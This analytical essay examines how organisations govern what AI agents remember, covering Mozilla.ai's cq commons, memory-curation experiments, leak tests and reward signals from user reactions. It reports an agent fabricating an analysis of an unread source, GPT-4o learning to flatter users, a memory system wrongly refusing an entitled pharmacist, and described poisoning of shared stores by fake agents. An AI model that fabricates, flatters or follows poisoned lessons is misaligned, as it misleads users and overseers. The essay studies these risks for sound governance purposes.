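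Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* proposes a design for agent memory in which an agent can nominate a fact but cannot save it. A separate layer of software checks the fact's source, sensitivity and purpose against the organisation's policy, and can reject it. Under this design, some facts should never become memories. In the paper's example, an engineering lead mentions that a project will finish on December 15, and the official schedule later moves the date to November 18. The agent should look up the date each time instead of remembering the remark. By the same reasoning, the retailer's agent should get refund entitlements from the current policy, not from notes about what shoppers accepted.

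### A system in which one person approves

Cuadros and colleagues document a working group of agents whose shared memory depends on a single human operator. In April 2026 its records included 12 events and 8 principles. Ten of the events had been ratified and two were still proposals, while the operator had ratified all 8 principles.

The system had earlier saved memories without review. An audit of the memory file found three false entries, each plausible enough to have lasted until then. After the operator introduced ratification, an agent made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator responded by ratifying a principle that agents should abstain when they lack evidence.

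The three false entries do not give an error rate, because nobody audited how many entries the system had saved in total. There was also no comparison group, so they can't show that ratification reduces errors. The invented analysis shows that reviewing memories does not stop an agent from making things up while working. The records don't establish whether the new principle made this rarer.

None of the 12 events is recorded as rejected, so there is no example here of the operator turning down a bad lesson. The clearest evidence of selection is in the system's register of its own versions. A reviewer found defects in one draft of the register and marked it as failed, and a revised draft later passed.

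The scale is also much smaller than a company's. One person can read 12 records carefully, but a single Claude memory store can hold 10,000. Cuadros and colleagues reduce the load by requiring ratification only for lessons that many agents will share, with lighter rules for an agent's private notes, archives and temporary project notes. They leave open how several people should share the role, particularly when those people disagree, which is a problem a large company would face almost immediately.

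### Who decides inside the organisation

"The customer organisation chooses" doesn't specify who within it chooses. In Claude Managed Agents, the developer has most of the practical control because they attach the stores, select the sessions, write the instructions and switch agents to the new memory. But a developer may know very little about refunds. Administrators, who set permissions in Salesforce's and ByteChef's products, know who should see a record but not necessarily whether it is right. The head of the complaints team is more likely to recognise a bad lesson, but their budget may benefit from it.

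The best choice therefore depends on the lesson. A workaround for a broken file format can take effect automatically, but a lesson about how to treat shoppers should need approval from someone responsible for their treatment, such as the retailer's compliance officer, even if this delays it by a few days. Anthropic's tools already allow this. The complaints agents would have read-only access to the shared store and write their suggestions to a separate one. A dream could sort the suggestions, and the compliance officer would check the result before the developer attached it.

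The people in the transcripts have less say than any of these staff. Anthropic requires the developer to list the sessions for a dream, but its guide includes no step for notifying the participants or asking for their consent, though an employer could add one. Employees can influence the result by correcting an agent as they work, but they may not know that the correction will last. Whether they have a claim to the know-how it contains is a separate question.

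Salesforce's *Agentic Memory and Context in Data 360* describes a human-resources agent that remembers personal details about an employee, including leave requests, choice of benefits and ongoing accommodation needs, so that the employee does not have to explain them again. Many employees would welcome that, but they might object if the same facts reached an agent that helps their manager plan the team's work. The employer's access rules determine whether that can happen. Chats between customers and human support staff can also feed the memory system, as Bhonsle and colleagues explain, so people who never spoke to an AI agent may have contributed to what the system retains.

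Someone who learns of an entry can ask the organisation to delete it. Because a dream keeps the original store and creates a reorganised copy, the retailer might then have to search both stores, their histories and the session transcripts. Such a request works best for an entry about one identifiable person. The lawyer note names nobody, so a shopper who wanted it deleted would probably have to argue that the retailer's practice was unfair, which is hard without knowing the note exists.

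## Mozilla.ai's cq: a public store of lessons written by agents

Many of the lessons a company's agents learn are about software that thousands of other companies also use. Mozilla.ai, a small company mostly owned by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation, wants agents to pool these lessons. Its project, cq, would give them a public store to search before they start a task, much as programmers used to search the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, March 2026) sets out the design, which starts with agents that write code.

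Wilson argues that agents working separately waste computing power by repeating each other's mistakes, and that the shared memory some vendors offer locks customers in. Under the proposal, agents would use an open format that works with any model, and people would approve each lesson before it spreads.

### From one machine to the public store

A lesson in cq is called a knowledge unit. It contains a one-line summary, a fuller explanation, an instruction, tags and a record of its history. Wilson's main example concerns Stripe, a company that processes online payments. Web services normally return the code 200 when a request succeeds and 429 when a program has sent too many requests. According to the example unit, Stripe returns 200 even when it has refused a request because the program sent too many, so agents should look for an error message inside the reply.

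The agent that discovers this saves it in a local store on the developer's machine, without needing anyone's approval. Five days later Alice, who works at a company called Acme, approves it for the company's shared store. Twelve days after that, a Mozilla.ai reviewer approves it for the public store, which the proposal calls the global commons. Developers who don't work for an organisation can nominate a unit directly for the public store.

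The unit's record contains an identifier for the proposer, both approvals with their times, and the dates of the first observation and latest confirmation. It also lists 847 confirmations from 312 organisations. Wilson made these figures up to illustrate the format. The latest confirmation is dated February 28, 2026, before Mozilla.ai started building cq that March.

The record does not include the session in which the agent encountered the error. It also identifies the second approver only as "reviewer_7f2a", so an outsider with a question would have to ask Mozilla.ai.

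When an organisation nominates a unit for the public store, its own copy stays in use. A separate record tracks the nomination, which has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the public store's reviewers have done | What the organisation learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| Accepted | Added the unit, perhaps after editing it | Where to find the public version |
| Synthesized | Combined it with other nominations into a more general unit | Where to find the new unit, and which nominations contributed |
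| Rejected | Declined it | The reason; it cannot resubmit the unit without material changes |

Wilson illustrates synthesis with three companies' lessons about webhooks, the automatic messages a payment provider sends to tell a shop about events such as a customer's payment. One company found that Stripe resends a message if the shop's server takes too long to answer. Another received the same message three times during a Stripe outage. The third advises keeping each message's ID so that the shop can ignore repeats. A reviewer merges these lessons into a rule about payment providers in general.

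The merged advice is sensible, since ignoring duplicates takes little effort. But the only specific incidents supporting it involve Stripe, so there is little evidence about other providers. A model may draft the merged text, and a person then approves, edits or dismisses it. The three companies can see the result, but the proposal gives them no vote on the wording.

### How confidence grows and decays

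According to Mozilla.ai's *Quickstart* guide, a new unit starts with a confidence score of 0.5, which rises as other agents confirm it. A developer's notes on version 0.4.0, titled *cq*, report that each confirmation added 0.1 and each flag, which marks a unit as wrong or out of date, subtracted 0.15. Five confirmations would therefore take a new unit to 1.0.

The score affects which lessons agents read. Commonplace, the project that compared agent memory systems, examined the code in March 2026 for a note also titled *cq*, and found this formula for ranking search results:

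relevance = (0.7 × tag overlap + 0.15 if the programming language matches + 0.15 if the framework matches) × confidence

Tag overlap is the number of tags that the search and the unit share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. Suppose an agent searches for "api", "payments" and "stripe". Wilson's unit has the tags "api", "payments" and "error-handling", so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. If the language matches but the framework doesn't, and the confidence is 0.94 as in the proposal, the relevance is (0.35 + 0.15) × 0.94 = 0.47. With no confirmations it would be 0.25, so agents that confirm a unit help decide what other agents will read.

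In Wilson's example, confidence starts to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation. This suits software that changes often, but it works badly for, say, a tax-filing service that companies use once a year. Confidence in a correct lesson about that service would fall for about nine months and be lowest when agents needed the lesson again.

The total number of confirmations can also mislead, because agents in one company often share a model, code and settings, and may all run into a fault that the company caused. Mozilla.ai's technical guide, *Architecture*, therefore gives more weight to confirmations from three agents in three organisations than to 800 confirmations from two organisations.

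This assumes that agents in the same company make strongly correlated errors. If the errors of any two agents in a company have a correlation of r, then by a standard statistical formula, n agents there provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 400 agents this is roughly 1/r, unless r is close to zero. Two such companies together provide as much evidence as about 2/r independent agents, which is less than three only when r is above two thirds. A correlation that high is plausible for copies of one model working on the same code, but less so for agents in departments that do different work.

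Separate organisations may also make the same mistake if they use the same model. In the design, each confirmation therefore includes the agent's model family, and agents see the breakdown by family when they retrieve a unit. Version 0.4.0 uses a fixed step of 0.1 regardless of model family.

Someone could also invent the organisations. When Mozilla.ai engineer peteski22 presented cq on the programmers' forum Hacker News (*Show HN*), one critic described how a network of fake agents could build a reputation with trivial but correct units and then recommend something destructive. Another participant suggested calculating trust separately for each user, starting from people that user already trusts, so that strangers who vouch for one another would gain nothing. But a third pointed out that an attacker's agents could be helpful until people trusted them.

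Even honest confirmations may not show that a lesson is right. A commenter called popey objected that an agent can follow bad advice for several steps before anything fails, so a confirmation may mean only that nothing obviously broke. A Mozilla.ai post, *First Line of Defense for cq*, contains an example that supports this, in which an agent fixes a memory leak by removing a loop that looks redundant. The loop also checked incoming data, so removing it opens the application to attack. Other agents could apply the same fix, see the leak disappear and confirm the lesson.

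The retailer's lawyer note points to another problem if cq spreads beyond coding, as Mozilla.ai expects it could. Agents at 300 retailers might independently and correctly confirm that customers who mention a lawyer accept half. But all these agents work for retailers, so their confirmations would leave out the shoppers' side. Unlike Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, cq isn't designed to check for agreement between people who usually disagree.

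### What works today

In *cq: Shared Agent Learning*, which announced the project, Wilson wrote that "knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." So far, however, Mozilla.ai has decided what enters the public store. When the company opened a hosted service in spring 2026, its launch post, *cq exchange*, stated that nobody outside the company could nominate or add units to the public store, but promised a way for outsiders to contribute. In late November 2026, the project's *Introduction* still listed community nominations as a plan and described the store as "currently seeded by Mozilla.ai".

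Wilson's proposal left open how to select reviewers and settle disputes. *Contributing*, the project's guide for contributors, explains how maintainers review code and refers people who contribute knowledge units to a separate agreement, but it doesn't answer either question. As Wilson outlined it, that agreement bars people from reviewing their own contributions but doesn't specify who appoints the reviewers or where a contributor can appeal.

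Sharing within a team is further along. When Commonplace examined the code, the team server hid new units from agents until a person approved them. The filters for personal data and malicious instructions and the checks on contributors' identity existed only in the design. The code deleted the local copy of a unit after sending it to the team server, contrary to Wilson's principle that a nomination leaves the original in place.

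Mozilla.ai has since added a check called VIBE, because people tend to trust automated suggestions and may approve a lesson that contains a password or personal details. When a developer asks the agent to review a session for lessons, the software sorts each one into "clean", "soft concern" or "hard finding". It suggests safer wording for a hard finding and leaves the decision to the developer. Mozilla.ai advises against automating two of the check's four parts, the ones that cover what a lesson exposes and whether its effects match its intention. But the software assesses all four before the developer sees the lesson. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that a developer facing a deadline may still approve lessons without scrutiny.

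The closest comparison is Spark, a shared memory for coding agents that Tablan and colleagues described in *Smarter Together* (2025). Its agents search for lessons, share new ones and give feedback, much like cq's. Wilson criticises Spark for keeping the store with a single vendor, Memco, and for having no process for approving lessons. Wilson is describing a rival, although the proposal also lists Memco as a possible partner. For now, one company controls what enters each store. However, cq's server software is open source, so a team can run its own server, while only Spark's command-line tool is open source.

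### Whether human review can keep up

Wilson asks whether human review could handle millions of contributions and suggests borrowing Stack Overflow's approach. People would earn the right to review, first within organisations and later for the public store. They would lose it if agents often flagged the units they had approved. Each reviewer would see two or three candidates at a time.

Suppose the public store received 10,000 candidates a day and each took one minute to review. The reviews would take about 167 hours a day, which is enough work for 21 full-time reviewers working eight hours without a break. If volunteers each reviewed three candidates a day, more than 3,300 would have to take part every day. A large organisation could pay 21 reviewers, so the volume alone does not make the plan unworkable.

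A bigger problem is that a reviewer can read the Stripe unit in a minute, but can't test it in that time by sending Stripe too many requests and inspecting the reply. At 20 minutes per candidate, the store would need about 417 reviewers. Merging similar nominations would shorten the queue, but each merged draft would take longer to check against its sources. The current design also doesn't allow lighter review for contributors with good records.

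Wilson concedes that reviewers cannot verify an agent's observation, because they cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made it. They instead provide what Wilson calls "legitimacy", a judgement that the unit looks correct, general and safe. Wilson considers this a pragmatic choice and compares it with the standard on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia.

That is a narrow kind of legitimacy, because it adds a human check but gives contributors no say in who does the checking. Plausibility is also a weak filter for text written by language models. The three false entries that Cuadros and colleagues found in their system's memory had all seemed plausible enough to be kept.

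Another of Wilson's examples shows how preparing a lesson for the public can weaken it. Twelve agents in four teams at a financial company confirm that an internal service needs a time limit of 15 seconds, not the documented 5, when it processes large batches. To protect the company, an agent removes the service's name and generalises the lesson, which now warns that internal services may need three times the documented limit at busy times. A reviewer approves it. All twelve agents had used the same service, so the general claim rests on one case. The public reviewer can't examine that case, because the agent removed the details.

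Automated tests could verify some units. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion suggested testing each claim in an isolated environment with dummy data and publishing the test alongside it. This might work for the Stripe unit, but not for the time limit, since outsiders can't access the company's service.

### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles that these systems tended to share. Wilson asks whether cq could adapt them. Unlike catching a fish, reading a lesson does not use it up, but bad contributions can still ruin the store for everyone, and reviewers' time is limited.

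| Principle | How cq compares | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Anyone can read the public store, and only Mozilla.ai can add to it | Yes |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Organisations set rules for their own stores, but the public store has one set of standards | Partly |
| Users can help change the rules | Anyone can comment or suggest code, but Mozilla.ai decides | No |
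| Monitors are users or answer to them | Agents can confirm and flag units, but Mozilla.ai controls the public store | Partly |
| Penalties start small and increase | Reviewers who approve bad units would lose privileges over time | Only in the design |
| Cheap, accessible ways to settle disputes | Wilson leaves this open | No |
| Authorities respect users' right to organise | The open-source licence lets any group run its own server | Yes |
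| Smaller groups nest within larger ones | Local and team stores work, but outsiders cannot yet pass units up to the public store | Partly |

Clear boundaries are easy to achieve while only one company contributes. The two outright failures concern who makes the rules and who settles disputes, and Mozilla.ai could address both without new technology. For example, contributing organisations could elect some of the reviewers, and a panel not involved in the original decision could hear appeals. Mozilla.ai should ideally set this up before it accepts outside contributions, because the first disputes may concern units that many agents already rely on.

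### Vendors, sameness and the irrevocable licence

Companies that sell software have a reason to influence what agents recommend. Proposals for related systems would have contributors stake money and lose it if a lesson proved bad. Wilson warns that a rich company could treat the loss as an advertising cost and keep submitting lessons such as "Always use our API", a risk the proposal calls "pay to pollute". In cq, any stake would therefore count for less than independent confirmation and human review. Wilson also suggests making new claims expensive and confirmations cheap, and flagging anyone who contributes an unusual share of the units on one subject. Expensive claims would deter spam but burden small contributors more than large vendors.

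These measures mainly address false or excessive contributions, but a vendor could also benefit from a true one. If a unit recommends the vendor's payment tool and the tool works, customers at hundreds of independent organisations can honestly confirm it. Their confirmations show that the tool works but not how it compares with alternatives. Human reviewers are supposed to check for vendor neutrality, but they'd need to know those alternatives, which is hard to do in a minute.

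Mozilla.ai has interests of its own. Wilson presents the company as a neutral steward because it does not sell language models or cloud computing. But the proposal describes hosting organisations' stores as a possible business and suggests using Mozilla.ai's own software to filter the lessons.

Wilson also worries that agents will become too alike, and admits that cq still needs a way to protect novel approaches. The scoring could make this problem worse, because agents that find a recommended method will often use and confirm it, which raises its rank, while an equally good alternative gets no confirmations and starts to fade after 90 days. Mozilla.ai could have some agents attempt tasks without consulting the store and compare their results, though this would repeat some of the work that cq is meant to avoid.

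Contributors also give up control of what they share publicly. Under the planned agreement, an organisation can withdraw the licence for a unit in its own shared store, but the licence for the public store is perpetual and irrevocable. This protects users, because a contributor cannot later demand payment or remove a lesson that thousands of agents depend on. However, if a unit reveals something confidential, the contributor has to rely on Mozilla.ai to take it down. Wilson is also considering mirrored copies and permanent storage for the public store, which would make complete deletion even harder.

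The agreement would free contributors from liability for what agents do with their lessons, and Wilson argues that contributors would not count as deployers under the EU's AI Act either. Reviewers would have a duty of care, but the only penalty Wilson describes is the loss of reviewing privileges. The organisation whose agent followed a bad lesson would probably bear most of any resulting loss.

Contributors who lost confidence in Mozilla.ai could set up a rival store with the same software. They might not be able to take the accumulated lessons, because the proposal grants the licence for "commons use" and does not specify whether a rival store would qualify.

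## Experiments on keeping, filtering and deleting what agents store

Researchers can test how stored lessons affect an agent's performance, which the people who review lessons for cq's public store cannot do. The researchers give the same agent the same tasks, change only the rule for what it keeps, and count how many tasks it gets right.

### Agents copy the cases they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments on three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one planned a car's path a few seconds ahead, and one identified attacks on a network of connected devices. Each started with 100 to 180 stored cases. For every new task, the software found one to four similar past cases and showed them to the model, usually GPT-4o-mini, as examples.

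The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. The researchers call this experience-following. It helps when the stored answer is right, but the agent also tends to repeat stored mistakes. If the software then saves the new wrong answer, the agent has two bad examples to draw on in later tasks.

The researchers compared four rules for adding cases to the store:

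| Rule | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what matches the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every new case led to worse performance than storing none on patient records and driving, and made almost no difference on network attacks. Storing only the cases that a language model approved helped a great deal on patient records, but the driving agent did worse than with its original cases alone.

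For the last rule, which the paper calls human evaluation, the researchers simulated a human reviewer by comparing each answer with the correct one. Real reviewers would miss some errors, so this row indicates what a nearly perfect reviewer could achieve.

To see how errors spread, the researchers reran the driving test with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. When the agent stored everything, or whatever the language model approved, it fell further and further behind the version with correct paths. Under the strict rule, it started behind but caught up after about 2,000 tasks.

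Deletion depended even more on the quality of the judge. In history-based deletion, the software tracks how well the agent does each time it uses a stored case, and removes the case if the average is poor after a set number of uses. When the agent's results were judged against the correct answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the language model judged the results, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The researchers attribute such losses to the judge removing useful cases. *Smarter Memories, Stronger Agents*, a summary for business readers from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, recommends history-based deletion but doesn't mention that it can lower accuracy.

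Removing cases that the agent rarely retrieved was safer. Under the strict rule, this cut the patient-records store from 1,012 cases to 302 without reducing accuracy.

### When the agent judges its own lessons

Many newer systems store written advice instead of whole cases. The agent writes lessons after each batch of tasks, and the same model decides which are useful. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems with three models on tasks involving operating apps, shopping online and doing simulated household chores.

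In one study, the same procedure could produce a good or a terrible set of lessons, depending on the order of the training tasks and on chance. In one setting, an agent scored 78.4 with no lessons. With each of three sets of lessons that it had written from the same tasks, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0.

One harmful rule required the agent to give a concrete answer whenever it marked a task as complete, but many of the tasks did not call for an answer. With rules like this one in its instructions, the agent gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model had tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. It had many examples of the agent following the rule, but had never compared the results with those of an agent that didn't have it.

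Pham and colleagues made that comparison with a randomised experiment. Their software sorts related lessons into eight blocks and, for each practice task, includes or omits each block with equal probability. The estimated effect of a block is

average success with the block − average success without it

The software uses blocks because a single lesson rarely makes a detectable difference. The variance of the estimate is about 4σ²/n, where n is the number of practice attempts and σ² is the variance of results within a task, which is at most 0.25 when each attempt is scored pass or fail. With 400 attempts, the standard error could be as high as 5 percentage points. If a lesson raised or lowered the success rate by one point, the effect would be too small to detect.

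The software keeps the blocks that help, then uses new practice attempts to compare the shortened sets of lessons with the full sets and with no lessons. The winning option scored 66.9 on average. Agents scored 55.5 with all their lessons, 54.1 with none and 53.8 with the lessons they had picked themselves, so their own choices were no better than having no lessons. Automatic selection worked well here, but it needed hundreds of practice attempts with results that software could check.

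Repeatedly rewriting notes can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the failures came from the repeated rewriting rather than from the solutions. The rewrites had merged different kinds of puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied.

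More capable models also declined. Zhang and colleagues let agents inspect, revise and delete their own notes over 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. In a related test, agents that could keep the original puzzles and solutions were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise them every time.

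Zhang and colleagues' results are relevant to OpenAI's and Anthropic's dreaming features because both rewrite earlier notes, although the study tested neither. Developers who use Anthropic's version can limit the damage by keeping the original store and the transcripts.

### When the facts change

A lesson that was correct when an agent saved it can later become wrong. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 tasks in four phases. A simulated agent had to choose the right tool for each task, and in one phase the right tool changed without notice. The researchers ran the test 50 times and compared success rates during that phase.

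An agent that kept everything it stored succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. Replacing old records with the latest success also gave 21.0%, because the agent kept choosing the old tool and had no successes with the new one to save. Clearing the memory after a failure raised the rate to 79.6%, and the researchers' method, TEPA, reached 95.0%.

TEPA labels each record with the kind of task it concerns and counts the evidence for it (s) and against it (f). It estimates the record's reliability as

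(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and withdraws the record if this falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. On its own, this rule would react slowly to a sudden change. A record with 20 observations in its favour would need 49 against it before the estimate fell below 0.3. A second rule therefore withdraws a record when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, provided there are at least three results to go on. Withdrawn records move to an archive, where an auditor can read them but the agent doesn't normally retrieve them.

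The 95.0% comes from favourable conditions, in which a script rather than a language model made the agent's choices and every record had a clear label. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the labels, success fell to 77.7%. In another test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. TEPA scored 89.0%, the same as overwriting the old fact, while keeping everything scored 58.3%. With a very long history, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly and keeping everything scored 35.0%. The method handles known facts with known replacements, such as a revised refund policy, but not every lesson an agent might store fits that pattern.

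Archiving also makes it possible to undo a mistaken correction. In an experiment in *MoM* (2026), a memory system accepted a wrong update and later learned that it was wrong, but not what the earlier value had been. The system restored the earlier value every time if it had kept a copy, and never if it had deleted it. However, keeping old values can conflict with requests to delete personal information.

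### Notes written by people and by models

Several experiments in 2026 compared procedures written by people with procedures written by models. The largest gap was in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and software. Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, procedures that people had written and checked raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

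In three of the combinations, the agents also wrote their own procedures before starting. They then scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no procedures, whereas procedures written by humans raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never found the procedures it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the procedures were wrong but confidently worded.

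The comparison favours the people because the contributors drew on existing expertise, while the agents had no practice tasks to learn from. The organisers also rejected tasks on which the procedures made no measurable difference, which probably increased the average gain. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment work, found that self-written procedures usually weren't enough there either, but notes that they might do better if an agent could test and correct them over time.

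Some of the advantage of human-curated procedures comes from software that people include with them. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), human-curated procedures raised the average score on financial tasks from 0.366 to 0.528, while those the agents wrote themselves raised it to 0.371. The gains were largest where the curated procedures included tested calculation programs. The difference in scores is therefore weak evidence about whether people or agents are better at deciding which lessons to keep.

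Automatically generated procedures can catch up with or overtake human-written ones when the method can use results to improve them. On the *SkillsBench* tasks, *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% for automatically optimised procedures and 56.4% for human ones. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reports a similar lead within its own system, 85.2% to 81.2%. But in two other coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, self-created procedures did slightly worse than human ones. In both cases, the researchers were testing their own methods.

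For some work, it may hardly matter who writes the notes. Software projects often include a file of guidance for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md. *Cortex* (2026) summarises evidence that files written by models slightly lowered success and files written by developers slightly raised it, though neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds of file increased costs. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) suggests that the model-written files mostly repeated existing documentation. When the researchers removed that documentation, the model-written files tended to do better than those written by developers.

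Khatri (2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*) ran two coding agents 288 times on real projects and found that how they received guidance made no measurable difference to correctness. The experiment could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, but not smaller ones. Most failures came from faulty code rather than missing facts about the project.

None of these experiments compared people with a model at maintaining the same notes for several months, a comparison a company would need before choosing between them. A company could also combine the two. In a production system described in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), an agent proposes a lesson along with the tasks it came from, the code, the measurements and the conditions in which it applies. A person then decides whether agents may use it on other tasks. This reviewer has much more to check than a reviewer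 of cq's public store.

### Leaks, contradictions and failed deletion

When several people share an agent's memory, curation also includes withholding information from people who aren't entitled to it. *GateMem* tests this with 91 simulated conversations in medical, office, education and household settings, with about 13 people in each. At 2,218 points in these conversations, someone asks the agent a question. The person may be entitled to the answer, may not be, or may be trying to recover something that the agent was told to forget.

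These are the results for the office conversations with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the test. A-MEM, Mem0 and ReMeM are dedicated memory systems.

| Method | Useful answers | Access failures | Forgetting failures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history given to the model | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% | 47.0 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0 |
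| A-MEM | 79.2% | 31.0% | 11.7% | 48.3 |
| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 28.8 |
| ReMeM (first of two variants) | 59.7% | 28.6% | 6.3% | 40.0 |

The combined score multiplies the share of useful answers by the shares of access and forgetting questions that the agent handled correctly. Giving the model the whole history scores about as well as retrieval with access rules, even though it mishandled a third of the access questions and retrieval mishandled a fifth. The score applies the same trade-off in every setting, although a hospital might accept fewer useful answers in return for fewer leaks and a household might not.

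In the medical conversations, adding access rules to retrieval cut access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but it also cut useful answers from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one example, a system using a weaker model refused a pharmacist who was entitled to see a patient's current medication. In another, a relative asked whether a chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. A-MEM marked its reply as redacted, but the reply still confirmed the infection.

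*GateMem* checks only whether an agent reveals deleted information, not whether the information has been deleted from databases and backups, so an agent could pass every question that tests forgetting while the organisation still held the data.

Live services have similar problems. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service they had built. They set up four groups of six agents, stored secrets in each group, and had every agent search for every secret. Of the 164 searches that should have found nothing, 72 returned another group's secret. A separate test of how facts spread found no such leaks in 80 attempts, so the rate depends heavily on how the agents search.

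Margalit and colleagues also found that an agent with low privileges could fetch another group's record if it had the record's ID. The software checked the agent's customer organisation but not its group. The team fixed this the next day, and all 36 such attempts failed in a new test.

When MemClaw accepted two conflicting facts, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But it rejected 206 of the 400 test entries before checking them for contradictions, because they looked like duplicates. "The refund limit is $50" and "The refund limit is $80" differ by a single character, so a filter meant to remove repeats can discard the correction and keep the old rule. Repetitive wording in the test entries caused some of the rejections, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use.

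MemClaw succeeded most clearly at tracking provenance. The researchers created 50 chains of four records, each derived from the one before, and could trace every chain back to its start and identify every writer. They acknowledge that an independent test would be more convincing than their own. They published their logs and the unflattering results, but did not compare MemClaw with any other service.

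Ding and colleagues warn that an attacker can also deliberately corrupt a shared store by adding an entry that does damage long after the attacker has left.

The survey of 435 works by Ding and colleagues found far more work on retrieving records than on forgetting them. Only 88 of the works deal with auditing how a system used its records, and only 72 with authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action. None of the 27 works with a rollback mechanism reports how often recovery from a corrupted record succeeded or what resources it took. A narrow search probably doesn't explain the imbalance, because most search rounds deliberately looked for work on governance. The imbalance is also shrinking. The share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, although rollback alone stayed below 10%.

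### What the scores leave out

In all these experiments, someone had already decided what counted as the right result. The driving data supplied the correct path, and *GateMem*'s designers decided which relative could see which chart. The scores measure how well a system carries out those decisions, not whether the people who made them had the right to do so.

The retailer's lawyer note could therefore pass tests of task success, leakage and provenance. The retailer could instead test whether shoppers got what they were owed, but it would still be the one choosing the test.

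## GPT-4o and Cursor: users' reactions choose what a model learns

A provider can also train a model on its users' reactions instead of on correct answers. When someone clicks the thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, or accepts a line of code that an AI suggested, the provider can turn that reaction into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. This training changes the model's weights, so it affects everyone who uses the model.

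In spring 2025 OpenAI added a signal from users' reactions to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the updated model within days because it flattered people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains models on its users' reactions several times a day.

### From a click to the weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Staff take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of good replies, written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

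The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. Users never see the replies a model writes during this training, so OpenAI has to estimate how they would have rated them. The usual method is to train a second model on past ratings, but OpenAI does not specify what it did for GPT-4o.

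People choose in advance which user reactions to record, how to convert them into scores, and how much each score counts. No one then approves a lesson such as "praise the user's business plan", which may come from thousands of clicks.

### How the weighting picks the winner

An invented example shows how much that last choice matters. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes two replies.

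| Reply | Main reward | User ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.50 |

If user ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

flattering = 0.60(1 − w) + 0.90w = 0.60 + 0.30w

candid = 0.70(1 − w) + 0.50w = 0.70 − 0.20w

When w is 0.1, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.63. The two replies tie at 0.66 when w is 0.2, and the flattering one leads by 0.69 to 0.64 when w is 0.3. The replies and the users' opinions are the same in all three cases. An engineer who raises w from 0.1 to 0.3 has therefore chosen the flattering reply over the candid one, perhaps without reading either.

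An unrelated change can have the same effect. Suppose ratings have a weight of 0.18 and the main reward 0.82, and the candid reply wins by 0.01. The engineers then add a third signal, for up-to-date facts, with a weight of 0.20 taken from the main reward, which drops to 0.62. Both replies score equally on the new signal, but the flattering one now wins by 0.01 because the main reward counts for less. If the engineers had added only ratings or only the signal for up-to-date facts, the candid reply would still have won.

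### The update of April 2025

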